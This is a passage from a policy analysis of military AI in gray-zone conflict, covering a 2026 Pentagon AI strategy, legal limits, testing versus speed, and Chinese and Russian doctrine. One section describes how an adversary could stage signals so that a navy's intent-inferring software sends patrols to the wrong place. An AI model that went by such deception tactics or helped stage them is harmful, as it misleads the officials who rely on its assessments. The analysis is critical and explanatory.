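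| Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency | Manage the models, tools and data, including AI, that provide intelligence for irregular warfare |
| Assistant secretary for special operations | Supervise policy and programs, and measure whether irregular warfare activities work |
| Combatant commanders, who lead forces in a region or a field such as cyber | Identify what their forces need |
| Assistant to the secretary for privacy, civil liberties and transparency | Independently oversee intelligence activities |

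The Department of Defense instruction mentions AI in only two places, both about acquiring or managing it. It sets no error rate for a program that infers intent and doesn't specify when a person has to check the program's conclusion. The assistant secretary has to measure whether activities work, but an operation can succeed despite bad advice, and nobody is specifically responsible for checking whether the software's advice was good.

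### The law outside armed conflict

The instruction requires forces to follow the Pentagon's law of war program and its rules on civilian harm where they apply. The law of war limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* (Diaz, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) playbook, explains that the facts on the ground decide whether an armed conflict exists, whatever governments call it. Under a separate test in the United Nations Charter, a state may use force in self-defense if it has suffered an "armed attack".

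When the answer to both questions is no, other bodies of law still apply. The Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states, and customary law prohibits coercive interference in another state's affairs. The law of the sea limits when a navy may board a foreign ship. Human rights law protects the crew, although governments disagree about how far it binds them abroad. Ordinary criminal law can also apply, and the officers of the *Fitburg* and the *Eagle S* faced charges under it.

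The American covert action statute matters most for software that shapes opinion. It covers operations meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the government's role. The president has to approve each one in a written finding and inform Congress, though the law exempts "traditional military activities", a phrase lawyers have long argued about. It also prohibits covert action intended to influence American politics, opinion or media. A post written for a foreign audience can reach Americans within minutes. Because the ban depends on intent, accidental spread wouldn't violate it, but an automated campaign could make that spread routine.

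All these laws regulate what governments do, but they provide much less guidance on how accurate a program must be before an official acts on its advice.

### The 2026 strategy and its projects

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months.

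| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways to fight with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning to strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulation with AI, and connect it more closely to development and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Replace fixed deterrence with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
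| GenAI.mil | Give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Use agents in office work |

Project Grant and Ender's Foundry, which includes DISCORD, are the closest to gray-zone conflict. The memo doesn't define "dynamic pressure". If it means changing the pressure on an adversary and observing the response, the project would have the same problem as COMPASS. A response is interpretable only if adversaries with different goals would respond differently.

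Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use" and told officials to use models free of company policies that restrict lawful military applications. Below the threshold of war, this removes a limit where the law provides few. If a president approved a covert influence campaign, for example, a developer's ban on fake personas would no longer be an obstacle. Supporters can reply that elected officials should set such limits, since voters can't remove a company's executives, and this is a good argument if the officials do set them.

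### What faster fielding does to testing

The strategy treats speed as decisive. Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates" in remarks reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

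Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons, so the board can't waive that. But much of the testing in Directive 3000.09 is only department policy, and software that infers intent already had fewer protections. Thirty days is also very short compared with existing test programs. DARPA planned 24 months for SABER's attacks on AI in vehicles and aircraft, and a company releasing a model every three months would release eight in that time.

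Faster fielding can improve safety, because a new model may resist attacks that fooled the old one and users may find faults that testers missed. The strategy calls for feedback from operators "within days not years". That works for software that routes supplies, where somebody soon notices if a truck goes to the wrong base, but much less well for software that assesses intent. An analyst may need months to learn why boats gathered at a reef, and by then the model that assessed them would be several versions old.

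Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether that is true depends on the task. Suppose a new model judges intent correctly in 80 percent of cases and the old one in 70 percent. If three months of testing cover 40 cases, waiting costs four correct judgments. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the new model has a hidden fault that testing would catch and that would otherwise cause a clash as harmful as 50 wrong judgments. Using the model immediately then has an expected cost of

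0.10 × 50 = 5,

so the agency should wait. If the chance of such a fault were 5 percent, the cost would be 2.5, and the agency should go ahead. For a model that only summarized shipping records, a fault might do a tenth of the damage, and waiting would make little sense at either probability.

The strategy will also encourage whatever it measures. It requires figures on speed, use and "mission impact", and the first two are much easier to collect. But frequent use may not mean that a program is helping the mission, since officers might consult it 50 times a day because it agrees with them.

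NSPM-11 could correct some of this. It required standard test methods within 120 days and a plan for an AI test range. But it also told agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed.

### Sorting uses by sphere

In *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, Plummer (2025) argues that the US government should decide which uses of AI are acceptable before they become habits. Plummer, a former defense official who works for an advocacy group, draws on the political theorist Michael Walzer, who argued that each sphere of life has its own principles of justice. Diplomacy should persuade people without cornering them. Information work should respect the truth and people's freedom to think for themselves. Military action must be necessary and proportionate,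 and economic exchange must be fair and consensual. Plummer calls AI "too portable" because a model built for one sphere can easily do damage in another.

Under the proposal, the government would prohibit using AI to deceive people on a large scale with deepfakes or invented personas, interfere in democratic processes, or surveil civilians outside conflict zones. It would require oversight and regular audits for restricted uses, such as predicting an adversary's wartime decisions or enforcing sanctions. It would encourage using AI for early warning and to protect infrastructure.

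Gray-zone actors deliberately mix the military and civilian spheres. A militia captain works as a fisherman on some days, so tracking his phone might be military reconnaissance or prohibited surveillance of a civilian. Analysts would have to know what he was doing to know whether they were allowed to track him. Plummer's lists of restricted and encouraged uses also overlap, since both include detecting disinformation.

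Plummer already says that the lists are only examples and that the framework should be flexible. A sensible way to resolve the overlap is to sort uses by the decision they support. A program that warns an election office about a network of fake accounts needs few limits, but it would need many more if it gave police a list of citizens who had shared the accounts' posts. For the captain, a rule could allow analysts to watch his boat at the reef but require separate approval to track his phone ashore. Such rules wouldn't remove the uncertainty about who he is, but they would limit the harm if he turned out to be a fisherman.

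Rivals may ignore these limits, but Plummer argues that restraint still benefits the United States because American influence depends partly on legitimacy. The argument is plausible for deception, since a government caught creating fake foreign citizens will have trouble persuading others to believe its next accusation. Plummer doesn't try to measure the benefit.

### State stewardship

Garcia and Giordano support defining irregular warfare mainly by "state stewardship", which is how much authority, entitlement and responsibility a fighter has from a state. They credit the idea to Chad Machiela and Seth Gray, who argue that asymmetry is a poor criterion because it occurs in regular warfare too. Officials are at the top of the stewardship scale, and criminals and insurgents without clear state sponsorship are at the bottom. Garcia and Giordano think commanders who lack clear labels may choose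 the wrong tactics. They expect groups near the bottom to prefer AI-enabled attacks that are hard to trace, because these groups have less to lose by breaking the rules.

In the gray zone, though, the attacker usually hides its stewardship. The men without insignia in Crimea were at the top of the scale, but a commander who needed that label to choose his tactics would have received it only after the annexation. By this criterion, the seizure might even count as regular warfare, although it is the best-known case of irregular warfare.

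A defender of the idea could answer that a definition describes what is true, even if no one knows it yet. The scale also points analysts to useful questions, such as who pays a crew and who can order it home. Software could then report a probability for each level instead of a single label. Stewardship is therefore worth investigating, but it is a poor basis for decisions that must be made before an investigation is finished.

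*Irregular Warfare, Part Two* (Garcia and Giordano, 2026) recommends a permanent intelligence center for AI-enabled irregular warfare, training to help military personnel and allies resist manipulation, planning doctrine that covers such threats, and a national research program. The center would attribute operations in nearly real time, which would help against a campaign that spreads within hours but would also create pressure to name a culprit before it had enough evidence. Finnish investigators needed months to build the *Fitburg* case, even with the ship and its crew in custody. The center could reduce this risk by first publishing what it had observed and naming a sponsor later.

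### The case for speed

Advocates of faster adoption argue that adversaries accept fewer limits and so learn faster. The White House accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every encounter in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. CSIS wants American forces to experiment in their own exercises, where they control the conditions, and to evaluate each system as they give it more autonomy.

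Most of this evidence comes from open war. A drone crew in Ukraine knows within minutes whether it hit the target and can adjust before the next flight. A navy at a reef seldom gets such clear feedback, so more attempts don't necessarily teach it more. An adversary's tolerance for error is also not always an advantage. One more false statement does little harm to a government that denies everything, but it can greatly harm a democracy that asks allies to trust its evidence.

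The evidence about Russia is also inconsistent. CSIS reports that nobody has fielded drones with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". There is better evidence that Russia is learning quickly than that it has achieved full autonomy.

The strongest reply is that delay also does harm, since islands, cables and outposts can change hands while officials deliberate. The proposal to experiment in exercises also answers part of the objection, because referees know what the other side intended and can tell the players within a day. Exercises can't reproduce a real adversary's intentions, but they would provide many more graded cases than real disputes do. This supports fast experiments but doesn't justify fast deployment in a real dispute.

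### Chinese and Russian doctrine and practice

Chinese military writers describe the cognitive domain as a separate arena of conflict, where each side tries to change what the other perceives, believes and wants. The idea builds on the "three warfares" (public opinion, psychological and legal warfare), which China's leaders approved for the military in 2003. Garcia and Giordano call "unrestricted warfare" a Chinese doctrine, but the phrase comes from a 1999 book by two air force colonels. The book reflects some officers' thinking and does not establish official policy.

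Russian theorists write about reflexive control, an idea from Soviet research in the 1960s. One side gives its opponent selected information so that the opponent freely makes the choice the first side wants. If a militia knew which signs a navy's software relied on, it could stage them, and the software's output would then lead the navy to send its patrol to the wrong reef. Showing that reflexive control worked in a real case requires evidence that the opponent would otherwise have decided differently. Such evidence is rare because governments seldom explain how they were deceived.

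The evidence that Russia and China act physically and online is much better than the evidence that they control what people think. Diaz cites a count of 151 Russian-directed acts of industrial sabotage in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. Russia often recruits local criminals for its operations. Russian drones entered Polish and Estonian airspace in September 2025, according to Diaz, and China has flown drones around Taiwan's outlying islands since 2022. Sabotage, recruitment and drone flights like these do not require advanced AI.

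Some of Diaz's attributions go beyond the public evidence. The playbook lists damage to the Nord Stream pipelines and the Estlink 2 cable as part of a Russian campaign. German prosecutors have pursued Ukrainian suspects over Nord Stream, and the *Eagle S* case has not established that Russia ordered the damage to Estlink 2. An AI system trained on such a list would learn to attribute unresolved cases to Russia.

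Most evidence about AI in influence campaigns concerns the production of material. The operators OpenAI banned used its chatbot to write posts, code and reports. Garcia and Giordano describe AI-enabled campaigns as adaptive and "self-improving", but they report no measured change in a population's beliefs. China's published theory therefore goes well beyond any demonstrated effect on opinion. Russia's sabotage is well documented, but it provides little evidence about Russia's AI.

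### Warning signs without an owner

Diaz's playbook covers deniable physical attacks, such as sabotage and assassination plots, but not purely digital operations or openly state-linked acts such as those of China's coast guard. Diaz identifies two gaps in how the US government handles deniable physical attacks abroad. No single agency is responsible for combining the warning signs before a crisis, and no permanent body organizes a rapid response across the government during one.

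AI could help with the first gap. Suppose the FBI learns that someone is recruiting an arsonist, the Treasury notices an odd payment, and the Navy sees a ship loitering above a cable. Each agency starts with a 5 percent chance that a hostile campaign is under way, or odds of 1 to 19, and each clue is three times as likely if there is one. An agency that knows only its own clue gets

3 / (3 + 19) ≈ 14 percent.

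If the clues are independent, a system that has all three gets

27 / (27 + 19) ≈ 59 percent.

No single agency would have much reason to raise an alarm, but the agencies together would. But if all three clues came from the same informant, the correct estimate would still be about 14 percent, so the system would need to know the source of each clue.

Searching for patterns among incidents can also turn up false ones. Diaz recommends reviewing the previous 12 to 24 months of incidents once officials suspect an attack. A review of 1,000 incidents would have 499,500 pairs to compare. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 looked connected by chance, the review would find about 50 false connections. People would have to investigate each one, and each might involve a different agency.

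The larger obstacle is getting the data. Long before modern AI, Task Force 714 improved its intelligence in Iraq largely because its commander persuaded agencies to share information. The Department of War's strategy lets its AI office order the release of the department's own data, and NSPM-11 calls for joint exchanges of data and models among security agencies. But private companies own most of the cables, pipelines and power plants at risk, and many of the first signs of trouble will appear in their records or in those of foreign governments. Agencies that buy separate systems could also end up with conflicting estimates and no one to settle the disagreement.

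Better predictions can't close the second gap. In 2023 the ship that had broken the Balticconnector gas pipeline reached Russian waters before anyone stopped it. Diaz blames the lack of an agreed response rather than a shortage of ships. The playbook recommends deciding in advance which agency leads for each type of attack and how much confidence each response requires. Early responses should be reversible where possible, so that officials can act before they are certain.

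For example, governments could agree that a 50 percent chance of sabotage justifies a radio call and sending a ship to follow the suspect, while boarding or a public accusation requires a much higher probability. The 59 percent estimate would then lead to a call within minutes. Without such an agreement, the same estimate could reach the FBI, the Treasury and the Navy at once, and each could reasonably assume that one of the others would deal with the ship.
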